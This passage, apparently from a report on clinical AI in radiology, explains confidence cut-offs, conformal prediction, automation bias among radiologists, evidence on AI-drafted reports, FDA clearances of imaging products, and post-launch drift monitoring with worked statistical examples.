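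Results also depend on which patients were tested. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports a system that tells radiologists how reliable its reading of a mammogram is, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. If 1% of women had cancer and the specificity was 90%, the same sensitivity would give a negative predictive value of 99.9%. The lower reported value suggests that cancer was far more common in the test set than in screening, so it is a poor guide to how safe a negative result would be in screening.

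The person who receives a case from the model can also be wrong. In an Israeli study reported by גואטה (2026) in *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה*, only about 37% of the diagnoses on difficult X-rays were correct, while the professionals' confidence stayed very high. A hospital should check that its readers do better than the model on the cases the model passes to them.

To set a cut-off for the model's confidence, the team needs labelled cases that score above it. If the model makes no errors on these cases, the team needs 59 of them to show with 95% statistical confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If half of all cases score above the cut-off, the team needs to label about 120 in total, and more if the model makes even one error.

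### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, built to omit the correct diagnosis no more often than a chosen rate. It works with any model that scores each possible diagnosis, even if the scores aren't calibrated.

Suppose a hospital accepts a 10% error rate and has 99 labelled cases that nobody used to train or tune the model.

1. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high result means that the model found the truth surprising.
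2. Sort the 99 results from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 90th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose result is at or below the cut-off.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a patient with probabilities of 60% for pneumonia, 25% for heart failure and 10% for metastases, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. For a patient with a 97% probability of pneumonia, it contains only pneumonia. When a set contains several diagnoses that call for different treatment, a person should review the case.

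If the new patient resembles the 99 others, the result for that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. With the cut-off at the 90th place, that result therefore falls at or below it at least 90 times in 100. This guarantee holds even for a poor model, but such a model produces sets too long to be useful.

The 90% is an average over similar patients and over the different sets of 99 cases that could have been drawn. For a particular cut-off, the true figure will usually lie between about 83% and 95%. The 90% also does not apply to each disease separately. If 5% of patients have cancer, the sets could leave out cancer for every patient who has it and still contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients.

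The team can limit the error rate for a rare disease by setting its cut-off from patients who have that disease. A 10% error rate requires at least nine such patients, and with only nine, the cut-off is the largest of their results. Using 99 patients gives a steadier cut-off, but at 2% prevalence the team would have to review about 4,950 consecutive cases to find them.

The guarantee fails under distribution shift, because new patients don't resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the hospital gets a new scanner, and on its images the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability below the 15% cutoff for three patients in ten. The sets then omit the correct diagnosis 30% of the time, but the software still displays "90%". The guarantee also fails if the team counts several slices from one patient as separate cases.

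Platt scaling, isotonic regression and a fixed cut-off for handing cases over all rely on the same assumption, that future patients will resemble past ones. A hospital can test this by labelling a new batch of cases periodically and after every change of scanner, prompt or model version. At a target error rate of 10%, about 10 of the next 100 prediction sets should omit the correct answer. If 20 or more do, either the patients have changed or the original cut-off was poor by chance. Either way, the team should recalibrate before anyone relies on the displayed confidence.

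## What happens when clinicians work with the output

The final diagnosis depends on both the model and the radiologist, whether the model passes its uncertain cases to the radiologist or drafts every report. The model's accuracy alone does not predict their combined accuracy, because radiologists read images differently once they have seen its output. They accept some wrong suggestions, reject some right ones, and may search an image less carefully when a draft exists.

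### The accuracy of reader and model together

For a single disease, the sensitivity of the pair is

combined sensitivity = s × a + (1 − s) × c

where s is the model's sensitivity, a is the share of its correct flags that the reader accepts, and c is the share of its missed cases that the reader finds anyway. A test of the model by itself measures only s. Suppose readers accept 97% of correct flags:

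| Model's sensitivity | Missed cases the reader finds | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71% | 93.1% |
| 90% | 71% | 94.4% |
| 90% | 39% | 91.2% |

Replacing the 85% model with the 90% one adds 1.3 points if readers stay equally alert. If they come to rely on the better model and find only 39% of the cases it misses, the hospital misses more disease than before. A reader's c, the share of the model's misses that the reader finds, is also likely to be lower than the same reader's sensitivity on all patients, because the cases a model misses tend to be subtle ones that people also miss.

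### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a program's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

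| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The percentages don't carry over directly to a clinic, because the researchers simulated the AI and chose how often it would be wrong. The researchers also compared readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with correct ones, rather than to unaided readings, so part of each gap is the benefit of correct suggestions.

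In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a commercial product made by Lunit. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The set contained 40 cancers, and the AI missed 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. These are the two values of c in the first table.

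The readers did not always follow the AI. On 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious when unaided. Only two did so with the AI, although it had put three prompts on the images. The prompts' low scores of 35%, 35% and 10% may have reassured the readers.

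The readers therefore called fewer cases suspicious both when the AI had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. A general reluctance to recall women in the second session could explain part of the lost sensitivity. Less searching probably explains only a little of it. On the missed cancers, eye-tracking recorded 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without, a small drop compared with the 32-percentage-point loss in sensitivity. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

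AI can also help by directing attention. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Overall detection accuracy was higher with AI, although there was no evidence of a difference in mean sensitivity, specificity or reading time. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This helps when the AI has flagged the cancer, but radiologists could miss a cancer elsewhere in the breast.

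AI feedback can improve average accuracy and still harm particular patients. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that people interpreting radiographs were 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. With those effects, average accuracy improves whenever the AI is right on more than about 26% of cases. Students lost 9.6 points when it was wrong. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise found young pathologists the most vulnerable.

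Having clinicians read the image before they see the AI's answer only partly protects them from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. Radiologists who saw the AI's recommendation first went along with it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they read the image first, they changed a correct impression to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9%). Reading first still lets the hospital record the initial impression and count how often radiologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

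Adding heatmaps roughly halved both rates. AuntMinnieEurope reports that automation bias among junior readers fell from 41.7% to 20.0%, but senior radiologists were still misled in about one in six of the manipulated cases. A heatmap cannot prove what a model relied on, but one that highlights an implausible area may give a reader reason to distrust the answer.

### Reporting time and editing

A drafted report can influence the reader on every finding at once, and the radiologist signs the edited text. The main attraction is speed.

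The most informative study, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), took place in live care. Radiologists in a 12-hospital academic system received drafts from a model trained on the system's own data. The study compared 11,980 radiographs reported with a draft against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the model. Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds.

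Radiologists who did not use the model showed no change in speed, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. But radiologists selected the drafts through a template in the reporting software rather than being assigned them at random, and could have used them more often for simple cases. Eight of the 14 authors reported patents at various stages of application.

Time savings have been larger in experiments. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), a pilot with three radiologists, average reporting time fell by 24%, from 573 seconds with a standard template to 435 with a draft. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent* describes a retrospective comparison in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without drafts from AIRead, a commercial model. With the drafts, reading time fell by 42%, and the radiologists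 detected more pleural lesions and widened mediastinal silhouettes (a broader outline of the central chest).

Astra, a CT reporting model unrelated to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was trained on 90,678 pairs of scans and reports from five sites. Its developers report that at other hospitals, without local tuning, it sped up drafting chest reports by 29.6% and made abdominal reports 11.3% more complete. These gains were among junior and mid-level radiologists, so the figures don't show what a senior radiologist would gain. A more complete report can also contain more invented findings, which a measure of completeness alone would not reveal.

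Drafts need a lot of editing, though this does not always cancel out the time saved. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the median was 31 word changes per 100 words in drafted chest reports and 63 in drafts for other radiographs, but there was no evidence that the time saved differed between the two. *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads* (Yesil, 2026) describes a brain MRI study with a less favourable result. AI assistance cut initial reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but drafting the final impression increased editing time. Yesil concludes that the correction takes longer than the tool saves, but does not report the editing time.

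Normal scans are the easiest to draft. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* reports that radiologists approved 68.9% of drafts for normal chest X-rays without changes, compared with 52.6% for abnormal ones. Drafts from MedVersa, a general model for many kinds of medical image, did better than human reports in 95% of normal studies in its developers' evaluation, but matched or exceeded them in only 71% of all studies. The rate on abnormal studies must therefore have been lower. A hospital whose scans are mostly abnormal should expect a smaller benefit than one that reads many routine chest X-rays.

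In the Radiology Business report, the share of drafts that radiologists approved unchanged also rose, from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers attribute this to growing comfort with the tool, but greater comfort is not evidence that the drafts had become more accurate. A hospital whose radiologists edit less over time should check whether they are also missing more of the drafts' errors.

### Errors in the final reports

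Huang and colleagues had other radiologists review 800 finished reports, half of them written with drafts. The reviewers did not know which were which. They rated clinical accuracy from 1 to 4 and treated a finding as critical if reporting it wrongly would change the patient's immediate management. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups.

That result does not rule out a worthwhile improvement or a serious deterioration. If 4.8% of reports without a draft and 3.3% of those with one contained an important error, a review of 400 reports in each group would find, on average, about 19 and 13 with such errors. A difference of six could easily arise by chance. Huang and colleagues also counted corrections issued after a report was final, and found 16 before the model's introduction and 17 with it. With so few corrections, the true rate with the model could plausibly be anywhere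 from about half to twice the earlier rate. The count also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

The error rates of 4.8% and 3.3% come from a much larger study of First Read, an investigational report-drafting product from Aidoc. Aidoc released the results on November 30, and Imaging Technology News published them in *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray reports without knowing which ones involved First Read. They used a scale adapted from RADPEER, a system for rating how closely a reviewer agrees with a colleague's reading.

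| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| CT, reviewer agreed | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| CT, discrepancy rate | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| Chest X-ray, reviewer agreed | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray, discrepancy rate | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The announcement describes these as reductions of 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. The absolute reductions are 20 discrepancies per 1,000 CT reports and 15 per 1,000 chest X-ray reports, which would still matter across a whole hospital.

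Differences this large in so many cases are unlikely to be due to chance, but they could be due to selection. If the more careful radiologists used First Read, or if radiologists used it mainly on simpler scans, the reports written with it would contain fewer discrepancies even if the product had no effect. Randomly assigning cases would address this. The company calls the study preliminary in its release, and it has an interest in the result because it was testing its own product. The figures are a better reason to run an independent trial than to buy the product.

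MedVersa's developers likewise report faster writing and fewer discrepancies in their user studies. The 2024 pilot tested radiologists' review of drafts harder, because its researchers simulated the drafts with GPT-4 and put one to three deliberate errors in half of them. The radiologists worked faster, with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. The pilot had only three readers, so this result does not show that they caught the planted errors reliably.

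Preference ratings are weaker evidence than error counts. *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (2023) tested Flamingo-CXR, a vision-language model fine-tuned to write chest X-ray reports. At least one of two radiologists judged reports written by clinicians with the model equal or preferable to an expert's own report in 80% of inpatient cases and 66% of intensive care cases. This standard is lenient because, if the two judged independently, each would have to rate the assisted report equal or preferable in only about 55% of inpatient cases to reach 80%.

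A clinician's greater confidence after seeing an AI's output is not evidence of greater accuracy. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that residents who changed only their confidence after seeing the output mostly did so because they trusted the AI more than their own judgement, not because they had noticed something new in the image.

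The wider evidence is also weak. Yesil summarises a review of 101 studies of language models in medical imaging, none of which had a low risk of bias.

### What review can catch

A reviewer can check an invented finding against the image, but an omission leaves no sentence to check.

| Error in the draft | What the reviewer can check it against |
|---|---|
| Invented finding | The area of the image that the sentence describes |
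| Wrong side | The image and its side marker |
| Wrong severity | The image, though readers may disagree |
| Invented comparison | The earlier scan, if there is one |
| Invented phone call to the patient's doctor | The call record, since the image is no help |
| Omitted finding | Only a full search of the image |

*Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) gives examples of errors in reports on emergency department X-rays. One model, MedVersa, reported a pneumothorax that was not there and, in another report, added an unfounded statement about contacting a physician. On one X-ray, MedVersa, another model called Lingshu and the original radiologist's report all left out fluid around both lungs, so human review cannot be relied on to catch every omission.

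Suppose 1,000 draft reports include 100 with an invented finding and 100 with an omission. If reviewers catch 95% of the inventions but only half of the omissions, the signed reports contain 5 inventions and 50 omissions. The edit log, however, contains 95 deleted findings and 50 added ones. A hospital that monitors only the edits would conclude that invented findings are its main problem, although most of the errors left in the signed reports are omissions.

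Small or doubtful findings are the most likely to be missed. Huang and colleagues also ran their model as an alarm for unexpected pneumothorax, without showing the alerts to clinicians. It missed 9 of the 33 cases that met their criteria, and the radiologists had described 8 of those 9 as small, suspected or uncertain. The 33 cases came from the radiologists' final reports, so the count leaves out any pneumothorax that both the radiologist and the model missed.

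The same alarm also shows how a model could help catch findings that people miss. It identified a large pneumothorax that the preliminary reading of an emergency patient's image had missed. Because the alerts were hidden, the patient went home and had to be called back six hours later. A hospital could have the radiologist write a report first, then have software show any finding that appears only in the model's report. The radiologist would still have to search the whole image, but the experiment by Pesapane and colleagues suggests that some readers would change a correct answer when the model was wrong.

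Such a check is more useful when the radiologist and the model make different mistakes. In a large chest X-ray study that Yesil describes, model-written reports missed critical findings in 18.5% of cases and human-written reports in 17.8%. A radiologist who searched fully and then consulted the model could miss far fewer than either alone if these were mostly different cases, but the model would add little if they mostly overlapped.

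Before live use, a hospital can plant errors in draft reports for archived cases and measure how many its own readers catch. It should report inventions and omissions separately, because an average would hide the weaker result. If readers find 25 of 50 planted omissions, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from 37% to 63%. Readers who know they are being tested will probably search harder than they would on a busy shift, so the rate in practice may be lower.

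### How the mode changes the reviewer's task

A prompted chat model gives the reviewer free text, and its mistakes may be hard to anticipate. Mall and colleagues gave three general models a radiograph showing a fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. GPT-5.4 described a soft-tissue mass and intact bones, Gemini described a tumour of a tendon sheath, and Claude Opus 4.7 described a fracture of the radius instead. A reviewer who checked Claude's draft might delete the radius fracture and still sign a report that omits the scaphoid fracture. After deleting a false finding, the reviewer should therefore look again for the cause of the patient's symptoms.

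When radiologists found errors in Flamingo-CXR's reports, they most often cited the location or the finding itself, while errors in human reports more often involved severity. An attending radiologist used to checking a trainee's judgement of severity may need to pay more attention to side and position. Flamingo-CXR is fine-tuned, so fine-tuning does not make review simple when the output is a free-text report.

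Mall and colleagues argue that a familiar reporting style should make discrepancies easier to spot. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the opposite concern, that fluent, confident language may lead people to trust output too much, but notes that the studies it found did not test this directly. Until studies do, a hospital should not treat a draft as safer because it reads like a colleague's.

In-context examples can make answers shorter and more uniform, and so easier to check. But a chat model often takes its answer from the examples' labels. If the software retrieves similar cases for each patient, the reviewer should be able to open them and see how they differ from the new image. The reviewer should also consider diagnoses that none of the examples show.

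A linear probe or a classifier fine-tuned for one finding gives the reader a much narrower task, with only one question to answer, and the hospital can state how often the tool has been right. If the pneumothorax probe that found 88 of 100 cases had a specificity of 95% and the prevalence were 2%, about one flag in four would be correct, and about one unflagged patient in 390 would have a pneumothorax. Readers who find that three flags in four are false may start to dismiss the correct ones too.

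A zero-shot matching model also returns a narrow score, but without local testing the reader has no error rates to go with it. A specialised product in routine use shows what such figures look like. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) reports on 32,501 CT scans checked for clots in the lung arteries at Northwell Health. The software, also from Aidoc, agreed with radiologists on 98.18% of negative scans and 93.75% of positive ones. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, and radiologists who saw the software's result before reporting may have agreed partly because of it.

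When a model scores only one finding, the reader still has to search the rest of the image. Readers who have learned a model's weaknesses may look for the wrong mistakes after it is retrained or its prompt changes.

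## Evidence, approval and monitoring for clinical use

Good results from a reader study don't show that patients will do better, and makers of medical AI have rarely tested for that. A University of Toronto team examined 1,357 AI devices cleared in the US by December 2025, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices*. The team could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial, and only three studies measured outcomes such as death or readmission. The search would have missed unregistered trials, and the devices were not limited to imaging, but a hospital still can't assume that someone has tested its tool on live patients.

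### The order of evidence

The first step is a retrospective test on stored scans from other hospitals, because it cannot harm anyone and can end a weak project early. This test would have stopped the mammography models that failed abroad. But someone selects the stored scans, and they usually include a larger share of diseased patients than a normal day's list.

The next step is a silent trial, in which the hospital runs the frozen tool on every eligible live case and hides the output from those treating the patient. This tests the tool at the real prevalence. It also exposes faults that don't show up in a tidy archive, such as scans of the wrong body part, failed uploads and results that arrive after the radiologist has finished. The NeuroVFM team carried out a silent trial when it ran its model on every new head and neck study for a week. A hospital group that takes 1,500 emergency chest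 radiographs a week, with pneumothorax in 2%, would see 50 cases in under two weeks. It should run the trial for longer if some scanners or night shifts contribute few cases.

The hidden output will sometimes be right when the clinicians are wrong, as it was for the patient with a large pneumothorax who went home and had to be called back. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who will check disagreements and how quickly. A radiologist not involved in the patient's care could review them the same day. That radiologist should also read a random sample of cases where the tool and the report agreed, because otherwise the trial will not count disease that both missed.

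A silent trial can't show how clinicians would respond to the software's output, so the hospital also needs a reader study, in which the same people read cases with and without that output. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, lists one such study of ChestView US, which draws labelled boxes around suspected findings on chest X-rays. On 240 cases, the software raised AUROC by 0.158 for emergency physicians and 0.057 for radiologists. A hospital where radiologists read every film should expect a gain closer to 0.057.

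A prospective trial then measures what happens in live care, and a randomised one also removes the selection problem that weakens the First Read comparison. Two hospitals with equally accurate tools could get very different results depending on how they use them. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 38 studies of software that looks for urgent scans. Reordering the reading list cut the time to a finished report by 43.7%, while only sending a notification cut it by 7.6%.

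Most of this evidence is missing for report-writing models. Yi and colleagues describe one review in which none of the nine studies had tested its model on outside data, and another in which none of the ten studies had taken place in a real workflow.

STARD-AI, DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are reporting standards for studies of medical AI. They can help a reader notice what a paper has left out, but a study can follow one and still use a biased test set. A study of a foundation model should also report the model version, prompt, examples and operating threshold, since changing any of these can change the result.

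### What a US clearance covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 86 AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, 84 of them through the 510(k) route, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). This route requires the maker to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The maker does not have to test the product prospectively on people, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

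A clearance covers a product for a named function on named images, not for other uses of the foundation model inside it. In an early example, Aidoc announced a cleared product built on its CARE1 model in February 2025 (Shryock, 2025, *Aidoc secures FDA clearance for AI-powered rib fracture detection*). The clearance, which dates from December 2024, lets the product flag adult CT scans that may show three or more acute rib fractures.

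Aidoc tested the product on 308 stored scans from five US sites, with three senior radiologists setting the reference standard. The company's summary, published by the FDA, reports an AUROC of 0.972, a sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 95.1%. An unlabelled figure of 68.3% appears to be the positive predictive value at a prevalence of about 10%, although a third of the test patients had the fractures. In a hospital where 2% of scanned patients have them, only about 28% of flags would be correct.

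In January 2026, the FDA cleared a broader product, CARE Multi-triage CT Body, which looks for 11 findings on CT of the chest, abdomen or pelvis, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and injuries to the spleen, liver and kidney. The company fine-tuned the product from a foundation model and locked it, so it does not keep learning in use. FDA documents (2026) describe a test on 1,769 scans from six US sites, with 280 scans for each finding. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% for obstructing kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injury, and specificity from 95.7% to 99.3%.

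These results are strong but leave a hospital with several questions. The test scans differed from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that also supplied training data. Aidoc lists how many scans came from each scanner manufacturer but doesn't report accuracy by manufacturer or by sex. In the kidney injury test, men made up 74% of the patients with an injury and 39% of those without one, so sex alone would have predicted the label fairly well. Sex could not explain an AUROC of 0.998, but separate results would show whether the product works equally well for women and men.

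About half the scans in each test had the finding. At a prevalence of 2%, only about 48% of appendicitis flags would be correct at the default threshold. Aidoc also tested a threshold that raised sensitivity for appendicitis from 97.9% to 99.3% but lowered specificity from 97.8% to 88.5%. At that prevalence, only about 15% of flags would then be correct. A hospital therefore needs to know which threshold its product is using.

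False alarms also add up across findings. If errors on the 11 findings were independent, about 24% of patients with none of the findings would get at least one false alarm. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to occur on the same scans and many of the negative test scans showed other diseases. A silent trial would measure the real share directly.

The clearance allows the product to draw attention to a scan, but not to diagnose the patient or move anyone down the reading list. Clinicians who receive a notification must still view the full images. New findings need their own clearance. The FDA reviewed CARE software for four more CT findings, including pneumothorax, as a separate product and cleared it in February 2026. That clearance doesn't cover pneumothorax on a chest radiograph.

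DeepHealth's Chest XRay, cleared in September 2026, analyses radiographs and marks suspected nodules, consolidation, and abnormalities of the central chest and of the pleural space, such as pneumothorax. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes the product as built on a foundation model but gives no test results. The same underlying model already analyses more than 2.8 million examinations a year in Europe, but that volume is not evidence of its accuracy.

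Sectra's product listing *Chest Xray* lists ChestView US as the name under which Chest XRay was cleared in the US, so the ChestView US reader study is relevant. But that study concerned an earlier clearance. A buyer should ask DeepHealth for the test of the September version and, if the company relies on the earlier result, for evidence that it still applies.

Hospitals outside the US also need to know these limits. According to the Toronto researchers, cited in The Medical Republic's *AI health tools not actually tested on health outcomes*, other countries have traditionally treated FDA approval as a "de facto passport".

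### Breakthrough designations

A Breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's review of a device but does not authorise its sale. Aidoc received one in June 2026 for First Read, which is meant to cover more than 100 findings on chest X-rays (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). First Read extends the CARE foundation model into report drafting (Imaging Technology News, 2026, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*). The FDA cleared CARE for flagging CT scans, so that clearance gives no assurance about reports drafted with the same model.

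Harrison.ai received an FDA Breakthrough designation for its own drafting software in November 2026. The company's release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026), describes the software as investigational and neither cleared nor approved. According to the release, only 16% of Breakthrough devices have ever received marketing authorisation. The others have not necessarily failed, since some may still be in development or under review, but a designation is far from a guarantee of clearance.

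The release reports a pilot reader study in which drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In the company's internal tests, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That is an upper limit on the benefit, because a radiologist might reject a correct suggestion. The release does not give the number of false findings in the drafts, which a hospital would need to weigh against the benefits.

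### Responsibility for local changes

The FDA's letter to Aidoc refers the company to guidance on when a software change requires a new 510(k). Even if a change doesn't require one, the maker has to review, approve and document it. Hospitals can alter foundation models much more easily than they could alter older imaging software, so they need a similar process for their own changes.

When a clinician prompts a general chat model, the manufacturer has not tested that prompt on the clinician's patients. If the clinician gives GPT-6 Astra an abdominal CT and asks about appendicitis, Aidoc's clearance for appendicitis does not apply to the answer. The clinician has to check every statement against the images. The hospital should decide whether to permit such use and, if it does, keep a log of it.

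If a hospital chooses a fixed set of in-context examples, it becomes the developer of that setup, even though it does not change the model's weights. A named person should approve the examples, the prompt and any later change. The same applies if the hospital trains a linear probe.

Retraining gives the hospital a model that nobody else has tested. If the retrained model started from a cleared product, the clearance covers only the version that the maker locked and tested. Whether the hospital may use its own version in patient care depends on the country and the purpose, so it should get regulatory advice before a live trial.

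A predetermined change control plan lets makers get some future updates approved in advance. The FDA cleared Qure.ai's qXR-Detect, which marks findings on chest X-rays, with such a plan, according to AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software*. Innolitics describes qXR-Detect's algorithm as locked, with the plan governing future updates. In the second quarter of 2026, 12 of the 86 authorisation records mentioned a plan. The FDA (2024) lists no plan for Aidoc's rib fracture product.

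An approved plan applies to the maker's updates and does not let a hospital retrain the product. It also does not guarantee that an update will work as well on the hospital's own patients. The purchase contract should therefore require notice of each update and enough time to test it before it goes live.

### Monitoring after launch

The American Hospital Association describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA, 60 of which were involved in 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. A tool therefore still needs monitoring in use, even after it has passed every earlier test.

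Monitoring begins with a complete record of the frozen setup, including the model version and operating threshold. TranSpread's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026) summarises a Chinese review that recommends logging inputs, outputs, clinicians' edits, warnings and software versions. With such a log, a hospital can find every patient whose result came from a faulty version.

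The hospital also needs a standing test set, a fixed group of local cases with known answers that nobody uses for tuning. A frozen probe should return exactly the same scores on these cases every time, so any difference means the software has changed. For a chat model, only a difference larger than its usual variation between runs suggests a change. If a vendor hosts the model, the hospital should run the test set on a schedule, because the vendor may update the model without notice.

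To detect changes in patients or scanners, the hospital tracks the share of new cases that the tool marks positive and how often its results disagree with the final reports. A fixed test set cannot reveal these changes because its images stay the same. The hospital should label a new batch of cases and retest the tool after any change of model, prompt, examples, scanner or patient population.

Some programs try to automate monitoring and retraining. Yi and colleagues describe ReclAIm, which detected performance drops of up to 40.6% in 8 of 18 image classifiers and fine-tuned the models to within 2% of their original performance. A hospital should have such a program alert staff to a decline but leave the decision to retrain to people, because automatic retraining would put a new model into use with no human review.

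### A worked drift alarm

Suppose the hospital group uses the pneumothorax probe on its 1,500 radiographs a week, with the same sensitivity (88%), specificity (95%) and prevalence (2%) as before. The expected share of flagged images is

f = 0.02 × 0.88 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.66%

or about 100 flags a week. The standard deviation of the weekly count is √(1,500 × f × (1 − f)), or about 9.7. An alarm set at three standard deviations sounds when the count falls below 71 or rises above 128. By chance alone, that would happen in about three weeks out of 1,000.

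The team also counts pneumothoraces that the probe misses but that appear in the final report. It expects 3.6 a week and sets a second alarm at 10. The table shows the expected weekly counts if radiologists find all 30 pneumothoraces.

| What changes | Flags (alarm below 71 or above 128) | Known misses (alarm at 10 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 3.6 |
| Specificity falls to 85% on a new X-ray machine that takes a third of the images | 149 | 3.6 |
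| Sensitivity falls to 60% | 92 | 12 |
| Sensitivity falls to 0% | 74 | 30 |

The team can quickly spot the problem with the new machine by splitting the flag count by machine. The new machine's 500 images produce about 82 flags, where the team would expect 33. The team can then switch off the tool for that machine until it has tested the probe on labelled images from it. A real increase in pneumothorax could also raise the flag count, so the team should look at the flagged images before changing the threshold.

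The number of flags is a poor guide to missed disease. Even if the probe stopped detecting any pneumothorax, false positives alone would produce about 74 flags a week. The first alarm would sound in only about one week in three, while the second would sound immediately.

That second alarm depends on radiologists finding what the tool misses, and automation bias may stop them. Reading a random sample of unflagged images without the tool's output would avoid this problem but would take a lot of work. About one unflagged patient in 390 has a missed pneumothorax, so reading 100 of these images a week would find about one a month. The hospital can add more sensitive checks, such as following up patients who return within days or who have a CT soon after the radiograph.

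### Minimum evidence by mode and risk

The minimums below are the author's synthesis, not a regulator's requirements. Risk is lowest when the output only moves some images up the reading list, higher when a clinician sees the output while reading, and highest when someone acts on it without a radiologist's full reading. Each column adds to the evidence required by the columns to its left, and every permitted use also needs monitoring.

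| Mode | Changes the reading order only | Clinician sees the output while reading | Someone acts without a full reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, matching model | Local test with a threshold set on labelled cases, then a silent trial | Reader study with the hospital's own clinicians | Not justified by current evidence |
| Zero-shot, chat model | Local test with repeated runs and image swaps, then a silent trial | Reader study that counts invented and omitted findings separately | Not justified by current evidence |
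| Few-shot, in-context examples | Local test of the frozen prompt and examples, then a silent trial | Reader study that includes diagnoses absent from the examples | Not justified by current evidence |
| Few-shot, linear probe | Local test of the frozen probe, split by scanner, then a silent trial | Reader study | Authorisation for that exact function and a randomised trial |
| Fine-tuned by the hospital | Local test, split by scanner and patient group, at every site that will use it, then a silent trial | Reader study, repeated if retraining changes the kinds of error | Authorisation for that exact function and a randomised trial |
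| Cleared product from a maker | Clearance for this function, a local test and a short silent trial | Clearance for this function and a reader study with similar clinicians | Clearance for that exact function and a randomised trial in similar hospitals |

A single hospital could gather the evidence for the first column in a few months if it has labelled cases and someone to review disagreements. Few hospitals could run a randomised trial large enough for the last column, because serious misses are rare. Several hospitals would have to test the same frozen version of the tool together. If one retrained its copy during the trial, it would be testing a different tool.
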